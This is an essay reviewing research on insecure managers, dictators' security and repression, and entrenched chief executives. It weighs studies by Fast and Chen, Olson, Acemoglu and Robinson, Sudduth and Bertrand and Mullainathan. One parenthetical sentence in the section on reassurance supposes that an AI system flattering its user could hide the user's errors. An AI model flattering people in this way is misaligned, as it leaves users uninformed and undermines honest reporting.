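Some bosses mistreat people who could never take their job. They may do this to protect their opinion of themselves, because they doubt that they are good enough for the role or believe that other people look down on it.

### Feeling incompetent and being incompetent

How competent people feel can differ from how competent they are. A headteacher with a permanent contract, accurate accounts and the admiration of the town may still dread the school budget every spring and feel like a fraud. Another may get the figures wrong every year and never suspect it. Neither a headteacher's confidence nor her accuracy determines whether the governors can dismiss her or whether parents respect her post.

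Researchers can make people feel incompetent for a few minutes by asking them to remember a failure. This does not make them worse at their work, so these experiments show the effects of feeling incompetent but not how incompetent people behave. An incompetent headteacher who feels fine may do more harm through her mistakes than an anxious one does by losing her temper.

### Four studies of aggression

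*When the Boss Feels Inadequate* (Fast and Chen, 2009) reports four studies on whether powerful people become aggressive when they feel incompetent.

| Study | Participants | Power | Felt competence | Aggression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 workers | Reported power at work | Fear of negative evaluation, as a proxy | Self-reported |
| 2 | 98 adults | Recalled a role | Primed by the experimenters | Loudness of noise chosen for someone else |
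| 3 | 59 students | Everyone played a teacher | Participants' own ratings | Giving a partner a harder task |
| 4 | 163 workers | Reported authority at work | Wrote about meeting or failing a job demand | Self-reported |

In each study, powerful people who felt incompetent were more aggressive than powerful people who did not. The studies have different weaknesses, so together they are more convincing than any one alone.

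Study 1 uses people's worry that others will judge them badly as a proxy for feeling incompetent. But a capable manager with a harsh employer also has reason to worry about this, and some people are anxious in general. The study may therefore show only that anxious powerful people are more aggressive. The aggression could also cause the worry, since a manager who shouts at his staff has good reason to fear their opinion of him.

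Studies 1 and 4 also used self-reports of aggression, and someone who feels like a failure may describe himself more harshly in every respect. However, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *A Simple 'Thanks' Can Tame the Barking Boss*, workers with little power in Study 4 reported less aggression after writing about a failure. This is a reason to doubt the explanation, because general self-criticism should have made them report more. It is unclear whether writing a short essay would change how a manager treats his staff the next day or only how he describes himself.

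Study 2 avoided self-reports by letting participants choose how loud a blast of noise another person would hear. Power-holders primed with incompetence chose a mean level of 4.05, compared with 3.26 for those primed with competence. The difference is less than one step on the scale. The experimenters had also offered the noise as a legitimate choice, and most managers who want to hurt someone are not given such an option.

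Study 3 comes closest to an abuse of power. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *What To Do When the Boss is a Bully?*, the "teachers" learned that their partners were competing for a $20 prize, then chose whether to give them easy or difficult tasks. Teachers who felt incompetent were more likely to spoil their partners' chances. Their partners could not replace them and they had nothing obvious to gain, so a desire to keep the role is unlikely to explain their choice.

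Fast and Chen analysed only 54 of the 59 students. Nobody in the study played a powerless role, so it can show that feeling incompetent goes with sabotage among people with power, but not that the effect requires power. Study 4 provides better evidence of whether power is necessary, because the same failure prompt had opposite effects on people with and without authority.

### From self-doubt to aggression

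Fast and Chen's explanation has three steps:

1. Power raises the demand to be competent, because people expect more of someone in charge.
2. Power-holders who feel that they fall short of this demand feel less worthy as people.
3. They become aggressive in order to defend their self-worth.

According to this explanation, a headteacher who cannot understand the school's accounts feels worse about it than a classroom assistant would, because understanding them is part of her job. When she snaps at the bursar who explains them, the problem briefly seems to be the bursar's manner rather than her own lack of understanding.

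If a threat to self-worth causes the aggression, raising self-worth by some other means should prevent it. In Study 3, teachers received fake results from a leadership test, which rated some as having "excellent" aptitude and others as average. Feeling incompetent no longer led to sabotage among the teachers rated excellent.

That result fits the explanation, but praise for leadership could also have made the teachers feel competent again, without any wider effect on self-worth. Study 4 therefore used a boost to self-worth that did not involve competence. After the essay about a job demand, half of the workers wrote about a value that mattered to them, such as relationships or social life. The others wrote about why a value they cared little about might matter to someone else. Powerful workers who had recalled a failure reported more aggression only if they had written about a value they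 cared little about.

This is fairly good evidence for the second and third steps, although writing about something they love could also have improved people's mood or distracted them from the failure. The first step has less support because these studies did not measure how much competence people thought their position required. Power may instead have removed the fear that keeps a frustrated subordinate quiet. Approach-inhibition theory would predict this, and it would also explain why failure made the powerless less aggressive.

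The explanation also bears on the legitimacy experiments. The students in Granada who learned that they owed their position to favouritism also learned that they had scored very badly. If they chose weak assistants because they felt inadequate, they might have done the same even in a perfectly safe position.

### Gratitude from subordinates

Yeri Cho and Nathanael Fast later tested whether thanks from a subordinate could provide such a boost. In one experiment, described by the Association for Psychological Science, participants criticised a partner's written description of a picture. The partner was supposedly in another room, and the experimenters promised to deliver the criticism. Some participants then received a thank-you note from the partner.

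Participants in the high-power role who had been led to doubt their competence rated their partners more harshly than those who felt competent. The thank-you note eliminated this difference, and feeling more valued by others statistically accounted for the improvement. A low rating is milder than sabotage, but in a staff appraisal it could keep someone from being promoted.

An insecure boss rated a partner as less competent when the partner did not thank the boss for criticism, even though the quality of the description was the same. Subordinates who notice this will learn to thank the boss for whatever they receive.

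### Managers who do not want suggestions

An insecure boss can also harm an organisation without attacking anyone. *Managing to Stay in the Dark* (Fast, Burris and Bartel, 2014) studied managers with low managerial self-efficacy, who doubted their ability to do what people expect of a manager. The paper predicted that these managers would discourage employees from suggesting improvements, because even a friendly suggestion implies that something could be better.

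As predicted, managers in a field study who doubted themselves asked for less input, and their employees spoke up less. In an experiment, inducing this doubt also made people less willing to ask for suggestions and more critical of an employee who made one. Defensiveness helped explain these reactions.

Managers who feel incompetent could make the problem worse by avoiding advice. A headteacher who avoids the bursar's advice will make more mistakes with the budget, and each mistake gives her another reason to feel incompetent. If she was wrong to feel this way at first, the feeling could gradually become accurate.

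Managers also avoid suggestions for reasons other than self-doubt. *Why Managers Do Not Seek Voice from Employees* emphasises their personal control and long-term orientation. A manager who has no authority to change a timetable gains little by asking what is wrong with it, and one who expects to leave soon may not care. Reassuring either manager about their competence would not help. The experiment by Fast, Burris and Bartel shows that self-doubt can be enough to make managers averse to suggestions, but not that it is the usual cause.

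### Power without respect

People can be confident of their ability and still resent how others see their job. Fast, Halevy and Galinsky (2012), in *The destructive nature of power without status*, give the example of a reimbursement clerk, who may be very good at the work but get little admiration for it. They propose that low status makes people want to demean others, and that power frees them to do it.

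Researchers assigned 213 undergraduates to one of two roles in an imaginary consulting firm. Participants read that other students admired the "Idea Producer", who worked with important ideas, and looked down on the "Worker", who did menial tasks such as checking for typing errors. Each participant then chose what a partner would have to do to enter a draw for $50.

In a pretest, 58 other students had judged five of the ten tasks on the list the most demeaning, including barking like a dog three times and saying "I am filthy" five times. The other five were milder, such as telling a joke or doing press-ups. High-power participants controlled whether their partner entered the draw, and the partner had no such control over them. Low-power participants also set tasks, but a partner who disliked the tasks could remove the participant from the draw.

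High-power participants in the low-status role chose an average of 1.12 demeaning tasks, compared with 0.67 for those in the high-status role (p = 0.03). Status made no detectable difference among low-power participants. The effect of power therefore depended on status, as Fast and colleagues had predicted.

The difference is modest. Even the worst-behaved group chose only about one of the five demeaning tasks on average, and the pretest students had rated those tasks near the middle of the scale. One of the five, counting backwards from 500 in sevens, is more tedious than degrading. With about 56 people in each high-power group, an experiment would detect a true difference of this size only about half the time, so one significant result is not a secure basis for conclusions. Fast and colleagues suggest that a lack of status may have contributed to the abuse of prisoners by American soldiers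 at Abu Ghraib, but that abuse was very different from choosing tasks for a stranger one will never meet.

The experiment also shows how closely power can be tied to impunity. Unlike high-power participants, low-power participants had partners who could retaliate, and low status did not make these participants more demeaning. The possibility of retaliation may have restrained their resentment. If so, giving subordinates a way to respond could protect them even when nobody can make the boss's job more prestigious.

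*When the Bases of Social Hierarchy Collide* (Anicich, Fast and colleagues, 2015) linked power without status to conflict between people who work together. A summary from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2016) describes a vicious cycle in which people who mistreat colleagues lose more of those colleagues' respect and then feel even more disrespected. Subordinates may keep the cycle going by retaliating. Harvey Hornstein interviewed 100 working adults about abusive supervisors and found that retaliation was very common, and that some of it was aimed at the organisation instead of the abuser.

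Low status and feeling incompetent need different remedies. A reimbursement clerk who knows she is good at her job may need her colleagues to stop treating her as an obstacle, but she does not need a course in accounting. She may also need a chance of promotion, which Fast and colleagues think might also remove the urge to demean people.

### Reassurance, training, limits and replacement

Fast and Chen note that their findings imply flattery works, which may be why subordinates use so much of it. But their studies don't show that it makes a boss better at the job. Whether it helps depends on whether the boss's self-doubt is justified.

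| | Doubts are unjustified | Doubts are justified |
|---|---|---|
| Reassurance | Corrects a mistaken belief | Calms the boss but leaves the errors |
| Training | Adds little skill, though success may build confidence | Can remove the cause |
| Limits on the role | Protect staff but waste some ability | Protect staff and contain the errors |
| Selecting someone else | Loses a capable person | Ends the problem if the successor is better |

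The main danger is in the top right-hand cell. A headteacher whose staff praise her budget will be pleasanter in meetings, and the school will still run out of money in March. Subordinates also have the most reason to flatter when a boss reacts badly to criticism, so the leaders who most need to hear about their errors may hear least about them. (An AI system that flatters its user could have the same effect.)

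Self-doubt can also curb overconfidence in powerful people. *Power and Overconfident Decision-Making* linked power to overconfidence, but the link disappeared when powerful people were made to feel incompetent. Reassuring them might therefore reduce their aggression but make them overconfident again. It could also make them greedier, since De Cremer and van Dijk found that leaders took more for themselves after praise for their managerial skills than after criticism.

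Gratitude can also harm the people who express it. *The Harmful Side of Thanks* reports five studies, with 825 participants, in which people thanked a member of a more powerful group who had wronged them and then helped them. Expressing thanks made them less willing to protest, and they protested less. They also tended to forgive the wrongdoer and to see the existing system as fairer. The studies concern relations between groups, not between an employee and a manager, but a bullied employee who keeps thanking her boss might well become slower to complain.

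Study 4 used the least risky kind of reassurance, because writing about friendship gives a manager no false information about his budget. It leaves his errors as visible as before and may make him calm enough to hear about them. But the study measured aggression minutes after the exercise, and a manager who fails at the same task every week would presumably need something more lasting.

Training is more promising when the doubts are justified, since it could improve both managers' work and their opinion of it. But none of these experiments tested training, and managers can take an order to attend a course as an accusation. Requiring everyone in the same post to attend might do less harm to their pride.

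Limits on the role work even if the psychological explanation is wrong. A rule requiring two people to approve a dismissal protects a teacher whether the headteacher feels inadequate, feels superior or is in a bad mood. The limits should apply to the post from the start, because a headteacher who loses powers after a mistake may take it as proof that nobody respects her.

A leader who cannot learn the job may need to be replaced. Selectors would do better to test candidates on the work itself than to look for confidence, because confident candidates may be people who never notice their own mistakes. Selectors would also have to decide when to give up on a leader who is still learning, and the threat of dismissal may make that leader more defensive in the meantime. School governors can make this decision, but a dictator's subjects usually cannot do so safely.

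## Insecure rulers, short time horizons and repression

A dictator's own officers can often remove him safely, which his subjects can rarely do. Bove, Platteau and Sekeris (2017), in *Political repression in autocratic regimes*, cite a count by the political scientist Milan Svolik in which coups brought down 205 of 303 deposed rulers. A ruler who expects to be overthrown in a coup has little reason to look after the country for his successor. This is the main economic argument for letting rulers feel secure. Unlike the psychological arguments, it would hold even if fear did not affect a ruler's temper or judgement.

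### Roving and stationary bandits

Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, starts from a puzzle about China in the 1920s, when warlords controlled much of the country. The warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed his territory heavily and used his army to defeat a roving bandit known as White Wolf. Most people there apparently preferred Feng, even though Feng robbed them continually and White Wolf would soon have moved on.

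The economist Olson thinks they were right. A roving bandit takes everything, since whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit, and people who expect this produce very little. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out does better by taking only a share, because his victims then keep working and he can collect again next year. He also has a reason to stop anyone from killing his taxpayers and to pay for public goods such as roads. If he collects a third of any rise in national income, it pays him to spend another dollar as long as that raises national income by at least three dollars.

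Olson argues that a secure ruler shows restraint out of self-interest, not kindness. The same self-interest leads him to raise taxes until a further increase would shrink the economy so much that he would collect less. Olson compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle. In this theory, security makes a ruler less destructive but no less greedy, and his subjects still pay for his palaces and wars.

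All of this depends on the ruler expecting to stay in power. An autocrat who cares only about the coming year gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it will yield in that year. He also gains by defaulting on his debts and printing money. Olson thinks this is why subjects could sincerely shout "long live the king". It may also explain why so many societies accepted hereditary rule, although a king's son is almost never the most talented person for the job. An heir gives the king a reason to care about what happens after his death, and agreement on the heir makes a violent succession less likely.

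### When seizure pays

Suppose a ruler can seize an estate and gain 100 once, or tax it at 10 a year, starting now, for as long as he rules. Let *d* be his yearly discount factor, so that money arriving next year counts for *d* times as much as money today, and let *s* be his chance of staying in power from one year to the next. The second payment is worth 10*ds* to him, the third 10(*ds*)², and so on. Together the payments are worth 10/(1 − *ds*), which is more than 100 only if *ds* is greater than 0.9.

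If *d* is 0.97, the ruler needs a yearly survival chance of about 0.928 to make restraint worthwhile, so he gains more from seizure once his yearly risk of removal is above about 7%.

| Yearly risk of removal | Value of taxing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 333 | Tax |
| 2% | 202 | Tax |
| 5% | 127 | Tax |
| 10% | 79 | Seize |
| 20% | 45 | Seize |

A ruler at the threshold can still expect about 14 years in power, so he does not have to be desperate to prefer seizure. Impatience, like the risk of losing power, makes seizure more attractive. If *d* were below 0.9, even a ruler who could never lose power would seize the estate.

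In the laboratory, some insecure leaders behaved better, probably because they wanted to keep a position they valued. In Olson's theory, however, insecurity makes the position less valuable, so the ruler has less to lose by behaving badly.

The model treats the risk of removal as fixed, but a ruler's seizures can change it. Suppose he has ten such estates and faces a yearly risk of 10%. Taxing all ten is worth 787 and seizing all ten is worth 1,000. But if he seizes one and spends the 100 on soldiers who reduce the risk to 5%, taxing the other nine is worth nearly 1,150. A ruler may therefore seize a few estates to become secure enough that he gains more from taxing the rest than from seizing them.

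The model also leaves out how owners respond. If they expect to lose an orchard, they will plant fewer trees, the yearly tax will fall below 10, and seizure will look even better to the ruler. The ruler can promise to leave them alone, but Olson points out that no court can hold an autocrat to his promise. A ruler who fully intends to stay can therefore suffer from his subjects' doubts. The model doesn't include what happens to him after he loses power either, such as exile or prison.

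More seriously, the model covers only property. An orchard owner is worth protecting to a ruler because she pays tax, but an opposition lawyer brings in hardly any revenue. A ruler who plans to stay for thirty years may have more reason to silence the lawyer than one who plans to take the treasury and leave within a year.

### Half-secure rulers and reform

Olson's account implies that a more secure autocrat should generally be better for the economy. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) argue in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* that the relationship is more complicated, because a reform or new technology that makes a country richer, and so gives the ruler more to tax, can also weaken his hold on power. Factory owners may grow rich enough to challenge him, or workers may gather in cities where they can revolt. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the political replacement effect.

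In their model, a ruler decides whether to accept a reform that would multiply output by α. Citizens then learn how costly it would be to replace him and decide whether to do so. Any successor would adopt the reform, so blocking it gives citizens a reason to remove him. But accepting it causes upheaval that makes him easier to remove.

The ruler's advantage over a challenger is µ if he accepts the reform and γµ if nothing changes. The reform multiplies output by α. He survives with probability ½ + µ if he accepts it and ½ + γµ − (α − 1) if he blocks it, with both probabilities limited to the range from 0 to 1. He accepts if α times the first probability is at least as large as the second. The table shows a reform that raises output by 10% (α = 1.1), with γ = 3.

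| Ruler's advantage | Survival if he accepts | Survival if he blocks | Value of accepting | Value of blocking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (µ = 0) | 50% | 40% | 0.55 | 0.40 | Accept |
| Moderate (µ = 0.2) | 70% | 100% | 0.77 | 1.00 | Block |
| Large (µ = 0.5) | 100% | 100% | 1.10 | 1.00 | Accept |

The ruler with no advantage accepts the change because citizens are even more likely to remove him if he refuses. The very secure ruler accepts because he can safely take the extra revenue. The ruler in between refuses and gives up the extra 10%, because he is perfectly safe without the change and has a 30% chance of losing power with it.

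Acemoglu and Robinson interpret the uneven spread of industry in the nineteenth century in terms of how secure rulers were. On an index where Britain in 1900 is 100, industrial output per head in 1913 was 115 in Britain, 85 in Germany, 32 in Austria-Hungary and 20 in Russia. They describe the British and German landed aristocracies as secure enough to tolerate factories, whereas the rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary controlled politics but feared losing that control. The tsar at first opposed even railways, though defeat in the Crimean War seems to have made backwardness look dangerous too. His fear of industry was reasonable, since it brought unrest to the cities and eventually the revolution of 1905.

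These cases illustrate the model but do not test it, because anyone who already knows which countries industrialised can find reasons to call their aristocracies secure. But revolutions shook the German monarchies in 1848, which suggests they were not completely secure.

The model is still useful because the people who can remove its strongly challenged ruler are those who would gain from the reform, so his insecurity works much like accountability. A ruler who mainly fears his generals has no such incentive to reform, since they may be content without railways. Making him easier to overthrow might only lead him to spend more on the army.

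### What repression hides from a dictator

In August 1968 the Romanian leader Nicolae Ceaușescu denounced the invasion of Czechoslovakia before tens of thousands of cheering people. When he spoke in the same square in late 1989, the crowd jeered. He was visibly shocked, and he and his wife were executed four days later.

*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses his fall to introduce a problem that the economist Ronald Wintrobe described in 1998. The more people fear a ruler, the less willing they are to criticise him, so he knows less about what they think and has more reason to fear them.

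Suppose a ruler has a 40% chance of being popular, and that crowds always cheer a popular ruler. If they would cheer an unpopular ruler only 10% of the time, a cheering crowd raises the chance that he is popular to 87%. If fear makes them cheer an unpopular ruler 90% of the time, the same cheering raises it only to 43%, so he learns almost nothing from it.

Repression does not necessarily make a ruler less secure. Gehlbach and colleagues point out that it also makes a crackdown cheaper, since the secret police are already employed. In their model, a mildly repressive ruler can believe public displays of support, and so can the opposition, which therefore does not challenge him. A very repressive ruler ignores these displays and sends in his forces whether or not anyone was planning to challenge him.

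The dilemma is sharpest for a moderately repressive ruler who was probably unpopular to begin with. He bets that the public's cheering is sincere, and the opposition bets against him. Winning an election with some real competition can help him, because it may persuade opponents that he has support even if he cheated a little.

The model assumes that a crackdown always works, but a ruler's soldiers may refuse to shoot. In another model, by the political scientists Slantchev and Matush, repression makes any political action harder, so supporters become less likely to defend the regime, while opponents can become bolder under some conditions.

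Wintrobe's dilemma is a problem for anyone who hopes to improve a dictator's conduct by making him secure. Olson's argument depends on how long the ruler thinks he will last. A repressive ruler may be safe without being able to know it, and he could keep seizing estates because he does not trust his subjects' displays of support.

Dictators may also respond differently to trouble because they want different things. In *The Tinpot and the Totalitarian*, Wintrobe (1990) compares a "tin-pot" ruler, who wants only to stay in office and enjoy its luxuries, with a totalitarian one, who wants as much power over the population as possible. In his model, an economic decline makes the tin-pot ruler more repressive and the totalitarian less so, even if it makes both less secure.

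### Tenure and property rights

Clague, Keefer, Knack and Olson (1996) tested the theory about time horizons in *Property and Contract Rights in Autocracies and Democracies*. They could not observe how long autocrats expected to rule, so they used the number of years each had already ruled. This is a reasonable substitute if autocrats become more likely to stay in power the longer they have ruled, which seems to be the case. Between 1948 and 1982, the chance of a coup attempt was 32% in an autocrat's first year and 20% in his second, but below 10% in most years after the sixth.

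They used six measures of how well a country protected property and contracts. One was the share of money kept in banks rather than in cash, on the theory that people who fear confiscation prefer cash. The others were two risk ratings sold to foreign investors, a credit rating, currency depreciation, and the black-market premium on foreign exchange.

When Clague and colleagues compared each country with itself over time, five of the six measures improved significantly as an autocrat's tenure grew. The improvements were fairly small: as tenure went from two years to ten, the share of money in banks rose by about two percentage points, one investor rating rose by 0.8 on a 50-point scale, and the other rose by 0.9 on a 16-point scale. The ratings may also have risen because raters felt more comfortable with a familiar ruler, but that would not explain why people kept more of their money in banks.

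One objection is that good policies could lengthen a ruler's tenure, rather than long tenure leading to good policies. Clague and colleagues reply that voters should reward good policies more readily than a dictator's officers do, so reverse causation should produce a stronger link in democracies. Only one of the six measures improved significantly with a democratic leader's tenure. This is evidence against reverse causation, but it is not conclusive, because term limits can remove a democratic leader however good her policies are.

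They also tried to isolate differences in tenure that policy could not have caused, using the autocrat's age when he took power and how long his predecessor had lasted, but these predicted tenure poorly. The results were also mixed. Currencies lost value significantly more slowly under autocrats with longer predicted tenure, but people kept significantly less of their money in banks.

Another possibility is that able autocrats both last longer and choose better policies. To test this, Clague and colleagues accounted for how long each autocrat eventually ruled. Five of the six measures still improved with the years served so far, three of them significantly, so ability is probably not the whole explanation.

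The sample left out most communist countries, where some very long-serving rulers allowed little private property. Including them could have weakened the result considerably. Besley and Ghatak (2010) later found the opposite, that property rights were less secure under longer-lasting regimes. Security may well give an autocrat a reason to protect property, but the evidence does not show that secure autocrats usually do so.

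Secure democracies are a further complication because they protect property even though their leaders serve short terms. Clague and colleagues found that, across countries, older democracies had better property rights than newer ones. Within countries the pattern often reversed, which they attribute mostly to Chile, Uruguay and Turkey, where autocrats had carried out reforms between two periods of democracy. They argue that a lasting democracy protects property because its leaders cannot overrule the courts. For example, a judge can stop a prime minister from seizing a factory, even if she expects to lose office next year and might gain from the seizure.

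### Purges when a coup is unlikely

Sudduth (2017), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, finds that dictators are more likely to purge rivals when those rivals are temporarily less able to mount a coup. If insecurity made rulers harsh, purges should instead be more likely when the risk of a coup is highest.

In *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships*, a dissertation that covers military purges under 438 dictators in 110 countries from 1969 to 2003, Sudduth argues that dictators purge officers when the risk of a coup is low, to reduce the risk they will face later. The risk is often low just after a coup, whether it succeeded or failed, because officers then find it harder to coordinate against whoever is in charge. Goldring and Matthews (2023), in *Brothers in Arms No Longer*, likewise start from earlier findings that dictators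 purge military elites after coups.

The figures for the taxed estate show why the timing matters. A ruler's future revenue was worth 79 at a yearly risk of 10% and 127 at 5%. If purging a powerful general would reduce the yearly risk from 10% to 5% but might provoke an immediate coup, the purge is worthwhile only if the chance of a successful coup is below about 38%. If the general would win half the time, the ruler should leave him alone and perhaps reward him. A month after a failed coup, when officers don't know whom to trust, the general's chance may be only 10%, which would make the purge worthwhile.

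This helps to explain why dictators differ from the insecure leaders in the laboratory, who sidelined talented subordinates while their own position was at risk. Unlike those subordinates, generals with tanks can retaliate, so a dictator who has a motive to sideline them also needs an opportunity.

Sudduth's finding is strong evidence against the idea that dictators become gentler whenever the danger falls. It is weaker evidence against the idea that insecurity causes purges, because the motive is still fear of a later coup. A ruler who knew that no general would ever threaten him would gain nothing from a purge. But few dictators can know that, and outsiders who temporarily protect a frightened ruler may make it safe for him to arrest his rivals.

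Military purges are common enough to matter. The dataset in *Purging Militaries* covers 566 leaders in 116 countries from 1965 to 2005 and lists 1,007 purges. Their effect on the public is harder to judge, because a purged general may have been protecting civilians or torturing them.

### Repression and survival in office

Studies of repression against the wider population give more support to the claim that insecurity does harm. According to *Repression, Group Threat, and the Threat Environment*, Ritter (2014) found that the more secure leaders feel, the less likely they are to use political repression, and several other researchers have argued similarly.

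But repression also affects how secure leaders are. Escribà-Folch (2013), in *Repression, political threats, and survival under autocracy*, analysed repression and political survival, allowing each to influence the other, and concluded that repression makes a dictator more likely to survive in office. Both findings can be true, because threatened rulers may repress people precisely because it helps them stay in power.

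This makes it hard to learn about the effect of security by comparing new rulers with established ones. Suppose 100 rulers take power, half of them harsh and half mild, and none ever changes his behaviour. The harsh ones face a 5% risk of removal each year and the mild ones 15%. After ten years, about 30 harsh rulers and 10 mild ones remain. Three-quarters of the established rulers are harsh, compared with half of the new ones, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that long tenure makes rulers harsher. The same process could hide the effect if security did make rulers somewhat milder.

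Researchers can just as easily make the opposite mistake and conclude that repression shortens a ruler's time in power, even if it prolongs it. Rulers repress more when they are in danger, and rulers in danger often fall. Hospital stays can appear to shorten people's lives for a similar reason, because people who go to hospital are more likely to be seriously ill.

Successful repression may also leave few traces. A country where everyone is too frightened to protest may have fewer arrests than one where people still protest. A dataset that counts arrests would record the first country's ruler as both secure and mild, although he is secure because people expect him to be brutal.

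Analysing repression and survival together addresses the problem only if the researcher can find a factor that changes one without directly changing the other. Such factors are scarce: a war, a fall in the oil price or a larger army could easily affect both.

A ruler's secret diagnosis of a fatal illness comes closer, because it shortens the time he expects to rule but doesn't alert his enemies. But it may also change what he wants to do with that time, and historians know of only a few such diagnoses.

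## Entrenched chief executives and board oversight

Researchers struggle to tell how security affects a dictator's conduct, because he gains much of it through that conduct. Chief executives are easier to study because many American states have passed laws that made them harder to remove, even at companies that had not sought this protection. Economists have compared the later behavior of companies covered by these laws with that of other companies.

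Most of this research measures profits, investment and share prices. These can suffer when a chief executive runs a company badly without stealing anything, so the evidence shows more about whether people in secure positions use power well than about whether they abuse it.

### How executives become hard to remove

A chief executive is entrenched if she can expect to keep her job even when she does it badly. Shareholders who want her gone can elect directors who will dismiss her. They can also sell their shares to a buyer who will dismiss her, even if the board opposes the sale (a hostile takeover). Several devices make both methods harder to use.

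| Device | How it protects the chief executive |
|---|---|
| Staggered board | Only some directors, often a third, face election each year, so opponents need two elections to win a majority |
| Poison pill | Once a bidder's stake passes a set level, other shareholders can buy new shares cheaply, which shrinks the bidder's stake |
| Supermajority rule | A merger or a change to the company's rules needs more than a simple majority of votes |
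| Dual-class shares | Some shares, usually a founder's, carry extra votes |
| Combined roles | The chief executive also chairs the board that judges her |

Dual-class shares can give a chief executive the strongest protection against removal. Suppose a founder owns 10% of a company's shares, and each of hers carries ten votes while the others carry one. She has 100 votes for every 90 held by everyone else, so the other owners can't remove her, although they bear 90% of any loss.

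Karpoff and Wittry (2023) report in *Corporate Takeover Defenses* that over 99% of mature American companies and 92% of newly listed ones have at least one of six common takeover defences. Researchers therefore usually compare heavily protected executives with lightly protected ones.

Hubris, or overconfidence in one's own judgement, is separate from entrenchment and unrelated to how easily anyone can dismiss the executive. An entrenched executive may doubt herself and do very little, and a board may fire a hubristic executive a month after he makes a disastrous purchase.

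### Shareholder rights and share prices

In *Corporate Governance and Equity Prices*, Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2003) gave about 1,500 large American companies one point for each provision they had, out of a possible 24, that weakened shareholders' rights. They called companies with five points or fewer "democracies" and those with 14 or more "dictatorships". A dollar invested in the democracies in September 1990 grew to $7.07 by the end of 1999, compared with $3.39 for the dictatorships. After adjustment for differences such as company size and exposure to the market, the democracies still returned 8.5% more a year.

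Worse management by protected executives can explain the gap in returns only if it did more harm than investors expected. If investors in 1990 had already expected these executives to waste money, the shares would have been cheap by then and would have earned ordinary returns afterwards. Gompers and colleagues recognise this and say that they cannot make strong claims about cause and effect.

The gap also depended heavily on the largest companies. It was 0.71% a month when bigger companies counted for more, and 0.45% when all companies counted equally. In the second half of the period, the equally weighted gap was only 0.04% a month. Computer companies made up 22% of the democracies' market value in 1990, and the decade ended in a technology boom. In *Does Corporate Governance Matter for Equity Returns?*, Diavatopoulos and Fodor attribute part of the result to large companies and the Nasdaq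 bubble, and they found that the relationship reversed when they extended the sample to later years.

Bebchuk, Cohen and Wang (2010) found in *Learning and the Disappearing Association Between Governance and Returns* that the gap disappeared after the 1990s, and they propose that investors had learned to price the difference in governance. Learning could well explain a gap of zero, but it cannot explain a reversal, which suggests that at least some of the original gap was luck.

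Company valuations are a better guide than returns because they reflect what investors already believe. A common measure is Tobin's Q, which compares a company's market value with the value of its assets. By 1999, each additional point on the 24-provision index was associated with a Q about 11 percentage points lower. Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell (2009), in *What Matters in Corporate Governance?*, narrowed the 24 provisions to six, which they called the entrenchment index. They found that companies scoring higher on it had lower valuations, and lower returns from 1990 to 2003.

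Other researchers have used the index widely, and Harvard Law School reported on its use in *More than 300 research papers have applied the Entrenchment Index* (2015). But one of the index's six provisions is the golden parachute, a payment to executives who lose their jobs after a takeover, and Karpoff and Wittry say most evidence indicates that these payments make takeovers easier. This is unsurprising, because executives who will receive a large payment have less reason to resist a takeover.

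A struggling company is a likelier target, so its executives have more reason to want defences. Its low valuation may therefore have led to the protection rather than resulted from it. *What Matters in Governance?* (2017), a research summary on CLS Blue Sky Blog, goes further and disputes the idea that stronger shareholder rights amount to good governance. Finding out what protection does requires a case where someone other than the company imposed it.

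### The quiet life

Thirty states passed "business combination" laws between 1985 and 1991. Under these laws, a raider who bought a large stake without the board's prior approval had to wait three to five years before merging the company or selling its assets. Raiders often paid for takeovers by selling parts of the target, so the delay made takeovers harder to finance.

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, used the fact that these laws apply where a company is incorporated, which may not be where it operates. For example, two factories in New York might belong to different companies, one incorporated in Delaware and the other in California. Delaware's 1988 law protected only the first company's executives, while a recession in New York would affect both factories. The data covered American manufacturing plants from 1976 to 1995.

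| Outcome | Change after a law | Average in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Production workers' wages | +1.3% | $7.61 an hour |
| White-collar wages | About +4% | – |
| Yearly chance that a company closes or sells a plant | −2.5 points | 9% |
| Yearly chance that a plant is new to the company | −1.9 points | 6% |
| Productivity compared with similar plants | −1.3 percentiles | – |
| Return on capital | −0.8 points | 21% |

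The unsupervised managers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study opened fewer plants and closed fewer, and their companies stayed about the same size, except that office staff grew by roughly a tenth. Economists had often assumed that such managers would build empires, but Bertrand and Mullainathan conclude that the average manager prefers a quiet life. Closing a plant means layoffs and a fight with the union, and opening one means finding a good project and perhaps learning a new industry.

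Approach-inhibition theory would not predict this, because security should make people bolder. The idea that people protect their positions explains it better. Closing a plant is unpleasant, and many managers may do it mainly because higher profits keep raiders away. Once a law keeps raiders away, those managers have less reason to close plants.

Whether these managers used their power worse depends partly on whose interests count. Shareholders lost money, but workers earned more and were less likely to see their plant close or change hands. Productivity fell, although some theorists had hoped that secure workers would repay a company with higher productivity. The fall was largest two or more years after a law, so it was probably not a temporary disruption.

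Some of the results are fragile. The rise in production workers' wages was no longer statistically significant when Bertrand and Mullainathan looked only at states that eventually passed a law. The fall in return on capital shrank from 0.8 points to 0.2 when they let plants of different sizes follow different trends. Protected companies had also acquired or built unusually many plants in the year before a law, so they were already on a slightly different path from other companies.

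A more basic doubt is whether the laws protected anyone. After Delaware's courts approved poison pills in the mid-1980s, executives had this defence in reserve even if their company had not adopted one, because a board can adopt a pill when a bid arrives. Baker (2023), in *State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much*, argues that this "shadow pill" made the laws largely redundant. He used newer statistical methods and found little evidence that the laws had a consistent effect on companies.

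The older method can go wrong because it sometimes uses companies already under a law as the comparison group. Suppose a law lowers productivity by one point a year for two years, and one state passes it in 1987 and another in 1988. In 1988 productivity falls by one point in both states, so a comparison between them shows no effect. The flaw hides real harm here, but it would exaggerate a law's effects if they faded after the first year.

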